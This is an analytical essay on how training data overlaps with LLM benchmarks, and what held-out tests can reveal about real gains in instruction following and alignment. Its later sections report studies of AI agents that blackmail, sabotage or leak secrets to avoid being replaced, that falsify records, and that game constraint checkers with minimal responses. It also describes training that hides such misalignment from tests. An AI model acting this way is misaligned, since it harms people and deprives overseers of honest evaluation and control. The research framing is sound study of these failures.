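Adding datasets one at a time can give very different estimates of their effects from removing them one at a time. Suppose a model scores 40 on a judge-graded benchmark, and two datasets come from the same generator. Adding either one raises the score by 10 points, to 50, because either is enough to teach the style the judge favors. Adding both raises it only to 51. Removing either dataset from the pooled data therefore lowers the score by just 1 point, so a developer who tests only by removal might conclude that neither affects this benchmark.

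Removing the safety data from Tülu 3's mix left its AlpacaEval score at 12.4, whereas adding safety data to Olmo 3's base mix raised the score by 14 points. The models, datasets and settings differ, so redundancy between datasets is only one possible explanation. But that possibility means Lambert and colleagues may be too confident in calling safety data "generally orthogonal" to their other datasets based on removal alone.

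Training on the datasets one after another doesn't avoid the problem. Chang and colleagues trained their model in eight stages and measured each stage mainly on the benchmarks it targeted. The instruction-following stage raised the score on Multi-challenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, from 31.1 to 55.8. The finished model scored 65.8, so the later stages on tool use, programming, search and human preference together added another 10 points. The published scores don't show which stage was responsible, or whether the model got better at following instructions or only at presenting its answers.

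None of these projects compared all three arrangements using the same base model, amount of data and tests. With six datasets, that comparison would need 15 models: a baseline, six trained on one dataset each, one trained on all six, six trained with one dataset left out, and one trained on a shared dataset of the same total size. If each run used as many GPU-hours as Tülu 3's fine-tuning, the 15 models would take at most about 2,900 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters and 48,000 at 70 billion. One run of each might not be enough, since the average score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when only the random seed changed.

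## Measuring gains on held-out tasks

However carefully developers build their datasets, they need a test to find out how much of a gain carries over to other tasks. The usual test is a held-out task, one that nobody built training data for and that did not guide development. The difficulty is deciding how different a task must be to count as held out.

### Holding out whole groups of tasks

In 2021, two projects fine-tuned language models on dozens of existing datasets rewritten as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei and colleagues at Google sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups to train a model called FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh and colleagues trained a model called T0 in a similar way. Both teams wanted to know whether a model trained to follow instructions for some tasks could follow them for a new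 one.

Many datasets test natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model trained on all but one of them would already be well practised at the task when tested on the last. Wei and colleagues therefore removed every inference dataset from training before testing on any of them. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is very similar to deciding whether one implies the other. This required a separate model for each group of datasets they tested. Sanh and colleagues held out one fixed set of tasks, including inference, so they could test all of them with the same model.

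Even when a whole group of tasks is held out, it can share features with the training data. FLAN's prompts for classification tasks all listed the permitted answers after the same marker word, so training on sentiment or topic classification also prepared the model for the layout of the natural language inference questions.

### A table of training sets and benchmarks

A score on a held-out task doesn't show which dataset produced it. To find out, a developer can make a table of scores with a row for each combination of training data and a column for each benchmark. Suppose a developer has one synthetic dataset built for benchmark A and another for benchmark B, which tests a different skill. The developer also writes A′, a reworded version of A that tests the same skill, and uses it only for this comparison.

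| Training data | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 50 | 50 |
| A's data | 62 | 55 |
| A's data and B's data | 66 | 56 |

The developer would report a gain of 16 points on A. Only 6 of those points appear on the twin, so 10 are specific to A. To find out how much each dataset contributes, we compare neighbouring rows. B's data raises A by 4 points and the twin by 1, so the part specific to A is

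$$(66 - 62) - (56 - 55) = 3.$$

The same calculation gives 7 points for A's own data. It applies the Inflation Score's subtraction to one dataset at a time. The 3 points for B's data are an estimate of cross-task contamination, since the developer built that data for another task. The 1 point that B's data adds to the twin may be useful transfer.

This reading assumes that a real improvement in the skill raises A and A′ by the same number of points. If A′ is harder to improve on, some of the real improvement will look specific to A. It also assumes that A′ lacks whatever A shares with the training data. If both versions use four lettered options or the same judge, practice with that format or judge raises both scores and cancels out, so the 10 points understate the inflation.

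As with the pooled datasets in the previous section, the answer also depends on what else the model has trained on. If a fourth model, trained only on B's data, scored 58 on A and 52 on A′, the part specific to A would be 6 points instead of 3. Adding B's data also makes the training set larger, so the developer needs another row in which unrelated data of the same size replaces B's data.

Sampling error is a bigger problem than most tables of scores suggest. With 500 questions in each benchmark, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 3-point estimate combines four scores, so if their errors were independent, its standard error would be about 4.4 points and its 95% interval would run from about −6 to 12. The errors are partly shared, because both models answer the same questions. If one model is right and the other wrong on only 10% of the questions, the standard error falls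 to about 2 points, but a 3-point estimate could still easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,000 questions in each benchmark. The total of 10 points is more reliable, since it is more than twice its standard error even if the errors are independent.

None of this includes the variation between training runs. Changing only the random seed moved one Tülu 3 model's average score by more than 2 points, so a developer trying to detect a 3-point effect should train each row several times.

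### New constraints for an old skill

Instruction following is a natural place to use a twin because many developers have built data around IFEval's 25 constraint types. The templates in SmolTalk came from IFEval, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, note that Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4 340B describes combining synthetic instructions with IFEval's constraints. They built IFBench to test the same skill with 58 new constraints. One requires the response to contain two declarative sentences for every question. They attached the constraints to real user requests from an unreleased part of WildChat, and 300 prompts remained after people checked that each constraint suited its request.

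In 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, some with as few as 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's constraints. The scores alone don't establish this. The researchers aimed to include challenging constraints in IFBench, so a model that had never seen either benchmark might also do much worse on it than on IFEval.

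Their training experiments are more informative. They wrote 29 new constraints for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with programs checking whether each response met its constraints. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at different stages of training. The model in the last row started from the version after DPO.

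| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| After DPO and constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

Constraint training added 11.1 points on IFEval, whose constraints it included, and 19.1 on IFBench, a difference of −8 points. But IFEval had only 18.9 points left to gain, and the model gained 59% of them, compared with 26% of the points left on IFBench. The gain on IFEval was therefore smaller in points but larger as a share of remaining errors. The invented example avoided this problem because both benchmarks started at 50. When the starting scores are far apart, it is safer to report the result both ways.

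Whether IFBench was held out from this training is also open to dispute. Pyatkin and colleagues divided their new constraints into separate training and test lists to prevent contamination. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes IFTrain as designed to mimic the constraints of IFEval and IFBench. Both descriptions can be true, because no constraint appears on both lists but the same team wrote them to cover the same basic abilities. For example, IFTrain includes several exercises in copying parts of the prompt, and copying is one of IFBench's seven categories. By FLAN's standard, copying would count as held out only if the training data contained no copying exercises.

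### Two datasets and five benchmarks

Goldstein and colleagues report a train-by-test table. Each task in their own dataset, LIFT-Train, is to write a document that follows an outline, with separate constraints for each section. Programs check some constraints, such as the number of times a word appears, and a judge checks whether each section covers the required content. LIFT-Bench contains test tasks of the same kind. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and another on LIFT-Train. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the change from the base model in brackets.

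| Benchmark | Base model | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 (+5.2) | 72.3 (+1.1) |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 (+16.0) | 27.8 (+0.8) |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 (+2.8) | 82.2 (+39.9) |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 (−1.8) | 40.1 (+0.9) |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 (−0.8) | 32.7 (+0.3) |

Neither dataset targets the last two benchmarks, which use human-written prompts and check content as well as format. Training on LIFT-Train raises the score on its own benchmark, LIFT-Bench, by 39.9 points, but raises the score on each of these two by less than 1 point. The same generator produced LIFT-Train and LIFT-Bench, and the training reward was the benchmark's scoring rule, applied by the same judge. The model may well have become better at drafting documents from outlines, but there is almost no sign that it follows instructions better in general.

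Goldstein and colleagues instead emphasise that IFTrain lowered the two outside scores while LIFT-Train raised them slightly. These differences are small. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, and if each were marked right or wrong, the difference between two independent scores near 40% would have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The responses are better evidence for their view. During training on IFTrain, the median response to the validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some training responses contained little more than the words the constraints required. The model had learned to satisfy the checking program without doing the task. At that point, it scored 16 points higher than the base model on IFBench. The new constraints didn't expose the shortcut because IFBench also uses programs that check constraints and ignore the request. A twin therefore needs a different scoring method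 as well as different questions. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment, the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, which points to the same problem.

A third dataset shows that an entry in such a table can depend on the starting model. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, used 22,000 instructions with about six constraints each. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged the rest. The researchers applied the same training to an early version of Tülu 3 and to a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

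| Benchmark | Tülu 3 after SFT | Distilled R1 model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 → 84.5 | 59.9 → 75.6 |
| SysBench (following system prompts) | 33.2 → 54.7 | 16.9 → 26.5 |
| CFBench (varied constraints) | 63.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 68.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 → 22.0 | 16.6 → 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 78.8 → 83.4 | 87.0 → 90.0 |

On IFEval, both models gained about 16 points. On AlpacaEval, which the data did not target, one gained 14 points and the other lost 1. A developer who had tested only the model that gained on both might have concluded that constraint data makes chatbots generally more helpful, or that it inflates the judge's scores, but neither conclusion would have held for the other model.

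### Removing test items by subject

A developer can also take an existing benchmark and remove whatever is too close to the training data, instead of writing a twin. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) does this in EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. EMERGE measures how far harm spreads rather than how much benchmark scores rise, but it also has to separate generalisation from behaviour the model was trained on.

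EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous advice. Each item $x$ has a subject $\text{dom}(x)$, such as health, law or code. GPT-5 assigned the subjects and a person checked them. For a model trained on dataset $D$, the items that remain for behaviour $b$ are

$$E_{b,D} = \{x \in E_b : \text{dom}(x) \neq \text{dom}(D)\},$$

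where $E_b$ is the full set of items for that behaviour. A request for malware is about code, so it doesn't count as evidence that training on insecure code has spread to other areas. For that dataset, the rule removes 51 of the 400 items on dangerous content.

The rule removes every subject that a training set covers, even if only one example covers it. Three of the sycophancy dataset's 10,099 examples concern law, so the rule removes every legal question. It leaves only about half of the 3,202 items for this dataset, and 2 of the 400 on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Domingues and colleagues drop a behaviour from a dataset's results if fewer than 100 items remain. Strict holdouts can therefore discard many items, and they change what the average measures, since different datasets keep different mixtures of behaviours.

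EMERGE also uses matched controls. For 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, a second model trains on the same prompts with good responses, using the same settings and random seed. Domingues and colleagues measure the change in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r_b(M') - r_b(M)}{1 - r_b(M)},$$

where $r_b$ is how often the behaviour occurs, $M$ is the model before training and $M'$ is the model after it. If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, $\Delta_b$ is 0.5. The table shows average changes for models with similar changes in general capability.

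| Behaviour | Trained on harmful responses | Trained on good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| Hallucination | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Sycophancy | 0.13 | 0.00 |

Both groups practised the same prompts, so familiarity with the prompts can't explain the difference. The same kind of control would work for benchmark gains. A developer with a new honesty dataset could have the same generator answer the same prompts in the same layout, without telling it to be especially honest. If training on those answers raised the honesty score just as much, the original gain probably came from the format or the generator's style.

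Domingues and colleagues also check whether each model learned the task it was trained on. An unchanged score on a held-out task means little if the model didn't learn the trained task either. Their hallucination dataset had almost the maximum possible effect on hallucination in Ministral-3-14B and none in Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model also showed almost no spread of any kind, which they think may be because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

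The subject filter has a large gap because it never removes the items on abuse, discrimination and hostility to humans, which have no particular subject. It also doesn't account for the form of the request, so a model trained to give bad medical advice is still tested on requests for financial advice. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the reported intervals don't include variation between runs.

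### Crossing three subjects with four tasks

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the subject of a request from its task. They wrote prompts asking for advice, tutoring, a critique or a summary in medicine, finance and sports, which gave 12 combinations of subject and task, each with 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. They trained a model on harmful responses from one combination at a time and tested it on all 12, so each set of test prompts shared the subject, the task, both or neither with the training data.

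Misalignment spread more between prompts that shared a task than between prompts that shared a subject. Advice and tutoring affected each other strongly, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. The researchers found the same pattern in an artificial language where they could set exactly how similar the subjects and tasks were. If benchmark gains spread in the same way, filtering by subject removes the less important kind of similarity. This would fit the MMLU experiments, where practice on reading-comprehension questions raised scores on a test of general knowledge.

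The table below comes from a related experiment by Askin and colleagues, in which a student model learned to match the word probabilities of a misaligned teacher. It shows the percentage of the student's responses that were harmful but coherent.

| What the teacher was trained on | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Finance tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 74.8 | 45.2 | 25.8 |
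| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 | 24.5 |

The student of the medical-tutoring teacher did worse on medical advice than on medical tutoring itself. It also gave slightly more harmful sports summaries than the student whose teacher had trained on them. Medical tutoring evidently has a stronger effect overall, and medical advice leaves more room for harm. Subtracting both ways removes these general differences:

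$$(65.2 - 25.8) - (8.5 - 24.5) = 55.4.$$

A large positive number means that each student is relatively worse on its own teacher's combination. One result in the table is an apparent exception to the main finding: the first student was more harmful when only the task changed (74.8%) than when only the subject changed (45.2%). This is probably partly because medical advice is an easier target, since the second student was also more harmful on medical advice than on finance tutoring.

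### Three teams and one shared model

People who build alignment data often also write and grade the test, which may favour their own work. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*. Seven experts in three teams spent a year writing data based on Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions, producing 2,782 instruction examples and 5,386 preference pairs. The researchers pooled all three teams' work, added it to a general training set of about 2.9 million instruction examples, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model. A baseline model received only the general data.

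Each team's leader then wrote 50 new test prompts, and all three leaders compared the models' responses to all 150 without knowing which model had written each response. The table shows how often each leader preferred the model trained with the teams' data, followed by how often they preferred the baseline. In the remaining cases, they called a tie or said both responses failed.

| Judge | Team 1's prompts | Team 2's prompts | Team 3's prompts |
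|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1's leader | 64% – 2% | 18% – 6% | 24% – 12% |
| Team 2's leader | 72% – 10% | 31% – 22% | 45% – 16% |
| Team 3's leader | 76% – 10% | 40% – 20% | 42% – 16% |

All three team leaders preferred the new model most clearly on Team 1's prompts, so the larger gain there comes from the prompts rather than from Team 1's leader favoring them. That leader preferred the new model by 64% to 2% on Team 1's prompts, a margin of 62 points, and by 21% to 9% on the others. The other two leaders' margins on Team 1's prompts were 62 and 66 points, and both saw less improvement on their own prompts than on everyone else's.

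The reason those prompts improved so much is less clear. Team 1 wrote about half of the training prompts, and its test prompts mostly resembled its own training data. But Team 2's test prompts resembled Team 2's training data just as closely and improved much less. Team 2 also took 47% of its responses unchanged from existing models, while Team 1 wrote or edited nearly all of its own, so the model may have had less to learn from Team 2's data. Because every team's data went into the same model, we can't tell from the results which team's work helped on which prompts. Training three more models, each without one team's data, would provide the missing comparisons.

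The prompts also test new questions more than new tasks. The same people wrote them, on topics that the training data covers, and six of the 150 closely rephrase a training prompt. The new model's responses averaged 335 words, more than twice the baseline's 152, and longer responses won more often. Completeness was a grading criterion, so the teams intended some of that length. The score on a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge only fell from 74.2 to 74.0. That test doesn't measure whether a response reasons within the tradition, but the result suggests that the data changed how the model answers more than what it knows.

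### Why a gap need not mean contamination

A model can improve on one benchmark but not on its held-out counterpart because the counterpart is too hard, even if the training data isn't contaminated with the first benchmark. In Askin and colleagues' artificial language, changes spread less between subjects when the model hadn't already learned the task well. That comparison included only six tasks, but it fits the earlier case of TrueDetective, where a model scoring near chance could hardly have shown an improvement in solving mysteries.

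Some prompts also give a model few chances to show the behaviour being measured. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate, from the prompt alone, how easily each prompt allowed a coherent harmful response. After harmful training, models misbehaved more on the prompts with higher ratings. A model can easily give bad advice in response to an open question about a risky investment, but it has little opportunity to do harm when asked to summarise a passage of mathematics. If a safety benchmark consists mostly of prompts like the summary request, its score will barely change, whatever the training data contains.

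The training may also have taught a real but narrow skill. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this by changing the numbers in IFEval's constraints. For example, one model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges different from the test's scored consistently lower than models trained on the same ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the test's range alone, or better. A model that can keep a response under 30 sentences but not under 5 has learned something useful, and its training data didn't leak the test.

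Goldstein and colleagues found similar limits within their own benchmark. They trained Qwen3-32B on documents with outlines, documents without them, or a mixture of the same size. On tasks without outlines, the base model scored 60.4%, the model trained only with outlines 80.5%, and the model trained on the mixture 89.6%. The model trained only with outlines therefore achieved about two thirds of the mixture's gain on the format it was not trained on, while the model trained only without outlines achieved a little under half.

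Two new versions of a benchmark can help distinguish narrow scope from contamination. One rewords the trained constraints, and the other introduces new constraints in familiar wording. Suppose a model's score rises on the original benchmark. If it rises just as much on the reworded version but not on the one with new constraints, the model has learned those particular constraints. If it rises on neither version, the gain depends on the benchmark's wording. To check whether the new constraints are simply too difficult, the developer can train another copy of the model directly on examples of them. If that copy doesn't improve either, the version with new constraints was too hard to be informative.

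## When alignment training resembles the alignment test

Overlap between training and test does more harm when the test measures alignment than when it measures a skill. If training on similar problems inflates a mathematics score, users soon notice because the model gets their calculations wrong. Alignment tests often check for behaviour that is rare in ordinary use but harmful when it happens, such as an AI agent deceiving its operator to avoid a shutdown. The test may be the only warning a developer gets, and training on data that resembles it can teach the model to pass without removing the behaviour.

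Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of test scenarios that offer a chance to blackmail someone. It also falsifies records in 20% of situations that give it a reason to, but no test covers those. At this point the blackmail rate is a fair estimate of the falsification rate. The developer then trains the model on thousands of blackmail scenarios, and the blackmail rate falls to 1% while the falsification rate falls to 18%. The model has improved slightly, but the developer now has reason to think it is nearly safe and may give it control of the company's accounts.

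*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a case in GPT-4o. Researchers fine-tuned the model on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment, then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment. But when the researchers put a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) about coding in front of the same questions, the model still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of them. The repair worked in ordinary conversation, which the new examples resembled, but only partly in the coding setting where the model had learned to misbehave.

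### Training on scenarios like the blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published a set of fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can harm people to protect itself or its goals. In the best-known one, the agent learns of a plan to shut it down and finds compromising information about the employee responsible. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, an account of the company's attempts to fix this behavior.

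*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model with a harmful way of reaching its goal. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic published the scenarios after Sonnet 4's pretraining had finished, so the pretraining data could not have included them.

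The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, where the system prompt gives the assistant a strong goal and the situation offers an unethical way to achieve it. A judge model selected the transcripts in which the assistant resisted, leaving about 10,000, or 30 million tokens. Fine-tuning on them only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%, even though every transcript showed the right decision in a situation very similar to the test.

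They then changed how they generated the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt, for example to oppose deception, speak openly about unjust rules and leave the final decision to humans. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but it also discussed its ethical obligations. In one transcript, it works out that changing performance data would falsify records, says that the company's measure is unfair, and decides to raise this through proper channels. In a transcript generated without the instruction, the assistant rejects sabotage in a sentence or two.

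| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant resists and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more scenarios | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% came from the reasoning in the responses. Both datasets had the same kind of scenario and the same decision, so familiarity with the scenarios can't explain it. We might therefore expect the better dataset to have taught the model something general.

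The held-out results don't support this. Anthropic also runs a held-out automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of failures than the honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment there. They call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Spiesberger and colleagues found similarly shallow generalization with murder mysteries. Their control benchmark may have been too hard to show any improvement, but Anthropic's assessment was not, because the difficult advice data improved the score on it.

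Anthropic trained only two production models on the test-like scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4. Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has scored perfectly on the agentic misalignment test. For Haiku 4.5, that score mainly confirms that the training worked on scenarios like those in the training data.

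Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training). If the test covers nearly the whole fault, removing the symptom removes most of the problem. But they regard blackmail as one sign of a much broader failure.

I find this distinction reasonable but hard to apply in advance. A weakness to one jailbreak looks narrow until someone rewords the jailbreak and it still works. The developer can only learn how broad a fault was by repairing the tested part and then looking for the same fault elsewhere, with a test that the repair data doesn't resemble.

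### Advice about someone else's dilemma

In the difficult advice dataset, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one example, the person responsible for a power grid's cybersecurity asks how far to raise the limit on defensive actions that software may take without human approval. The last automated mistake cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay while staff wait for approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, asks what caused the earlier mistake, and suggests automating only the actions that are easy to reverse.

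Kutasov and colleagues generated the data in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it.
5. Generate a response under a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
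6. Have Claude reread the whole transcript alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

Claude Sonnet 4 did this work itself because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. Sonnet 4 therefore learned from its own revised writing rather than a stronger model's.

The final rewrite mattered most. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full pipeline's result. Without step 6, it was 19%, not much better than with no extra training. So being unlike the test is not enough to make data generalise. Advice transcripts with ordinary responses did slightly worse than the first set of honeypot transcripts.

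With the rewrite, training on 3 million tokens of advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the held-out assessment, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger honeypot datasets.

The advice data is less independent of the honeypots than it first appears. According to a more detailed description of the pipeline, the researchers gave the generator a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The prompts then tested those principles. The researchers also judged this dataset the best they had developed, partly because of its honeypot results. In the terms Kumaresan and colleagues use for their Tamil model,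 the honeypots had both data-design exposure and selection exposure.

The resemblance between training and test doesn't make the result an artefact. The training conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI, so the model had to apply the lesson in a very different situation. But the lesson was chosen because it suited this test, so the broader assessment is better evidence that the model improved in general.

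Anthropic's alignment data for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use. In another experiment, the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to simple chat environments for reinforcement learning, without changing the user's requests. Although the tools were of no use for those requests, honeypot scores improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

Agents use tools in their work, so a model that behaves well only when its prompt contains no tools has a real fault, which practice with tools helps to correct. This practice also made the training look more like the test, so it could be mistaken for the kind of format practice that raised MMLU scores. But the lettered options in MMLU seldom matter outside an exam.

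### Teaching the principles before the behaviour

If reasons generalise better than examples, a developer could teach the reasons first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that trains the model on synthetic documents about its Model Spec, the developer's statement of how it should behave. The model is then fine-tuned on good responses as usual.

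In a small experiment on the extra stage, the researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained a separate Llama 3.1-8B model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both models on the same conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Only the documents differed, so they must have caused the difference.

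The researchers then applied the method to agentic misalignment. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour in responses that included written-out reasoning. It includes a comparison model that had only the fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning only | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

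The training data is very different in form from the test. The fine-tuning conversations have a single turn. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, reads a long context, and discovers for itself that the company may replace it. It can then leak secrets or endanger an employee, and behaving well means accepting being replaced.

The training content closely resembles the test. The researchers wrote this spec to give guidance on self-preservation and on protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why the end may not justify the means, and it draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The test measures whether the model will harm people to avoid being replaced. The results are strong evidence that a principle taught in documents and short conversations can govern an agent's actions. They provide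 much less evidence about failures the spec doesn't discuss, such as flattering users or hiding mistakes when nothing threatens the model.

Part of the improvement might also come from training on extensive text about AI ethics, whatever the spec contains. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this. They compared specs with the same five rules, using equal amounts of training data. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding many detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. The content of the spec clearly mattered, though all three versions covered the same topics.

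An experiment by OpenAI shows why a test's distance from the training data should be measured, not just asserted. It builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which added synthetic documents about AI systems to the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and the effect shrank but persisted after later training.

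OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes using the same team's documents on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy read 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action, another read 230,000 in which it chooses the misaligned one, and a third read neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. The researchers tested them at increasing distances from the documents:

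- **Questions that had served as seeds for the documents:** the copies ranked in the expected order, with a clear difference between them.
- **Questions from a textbook on AI safety:** the difference was smaller.
- **Chat tests, including deception and compliance with OpenAI's own Model Spec:** the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same.
- **Agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat:** average scores did not differ significantly among the three.

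Someone who tested the model only on the seed questions would have called the method a success. On the chat tests, training on documents showing either good or bad behaviour left the model at least as well aligned as training on neither, and on one test the bad examples worked better than the good ones. OpenAI suggests that the topic itself may have had an effect by making alignment more salient to the model. Researchers who used only the good documents would have attributed any such effect to the good behaviour in them.

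This seems to conflict with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. But the two projects used different documents, and Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's targeted mathematics, coding and reasoning. Later training that supports what the documents teach may preserve it better than training on something else. On blackmail, one of the two chat tests where OpenAI's copies clearly differed, the good documents also worked better.

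### Good examples that cause harm nearby

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, found a kind of harm that alignment tests would miss if a developer kept them as far as possible from the training data, as the discussion above might suggest doing.

Researchers fine-tuned models on responses that were right in one context, then asked similar questions in a context where the same responses would be wrong. One training question asks whether a wildlife survey should filter out background signals or preserve them for later analysis. The response recommends keeping the raw recordings, which is sound scientific advice. The matching test question asks whether a smart-home service should get explicit consent before preserving background signals from people's homes. Llama-3-8B originally recommended getting consent, but after fine-tuning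 it recommended preserving the raw recordings.

The researchers built three such pairs of domains, each with 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions. For gender equality, the training data covered selecting farm animals by sex, and the test questions were about people. For privacy, the training data covered keeping and sharing research data, and the test questions were about personal data. For physical safety, the training data contained factual descriptions of danger, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions were about risks to people. A judge model flagged fewer than about 1% of the training responses as misaligned, and the researchers removed them.

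The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses from Llama-3-8B. General tests are represented by the standard questions for emergent misalignment.

| Test | Before | Trained on animal selection | Trained on research data | Trained on descriptions of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4 | **51.1** | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Privacy | 2.2 | 7.6 | **28.2** | 7.3 |
| Physical safety | 20.9 | 11.7 | 10.4 | **27.2** |
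| General questions | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The harm is mostly confined to the matching domain, shown in bold. The other three models, another Llama and two Qwens, show a similar pattern. Across all four models, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. Scores on two further benchmarks of general behaviour barely changed in most cases.

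The physical safety row would especially mislead a developer who had trained on research data, because misaligned responses fell by half, from 20.9% to 10.4%. Based on that result and those on the general questions, the developer could report that the new data had made the model safer, although its privacy advice had become much worse.

Shared wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers rewrote the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the originals, misalignment fell but stayed well above its starting level. The models' internal representations of the training and test questions were similar, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar directions. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most settings, which supports their explanation.

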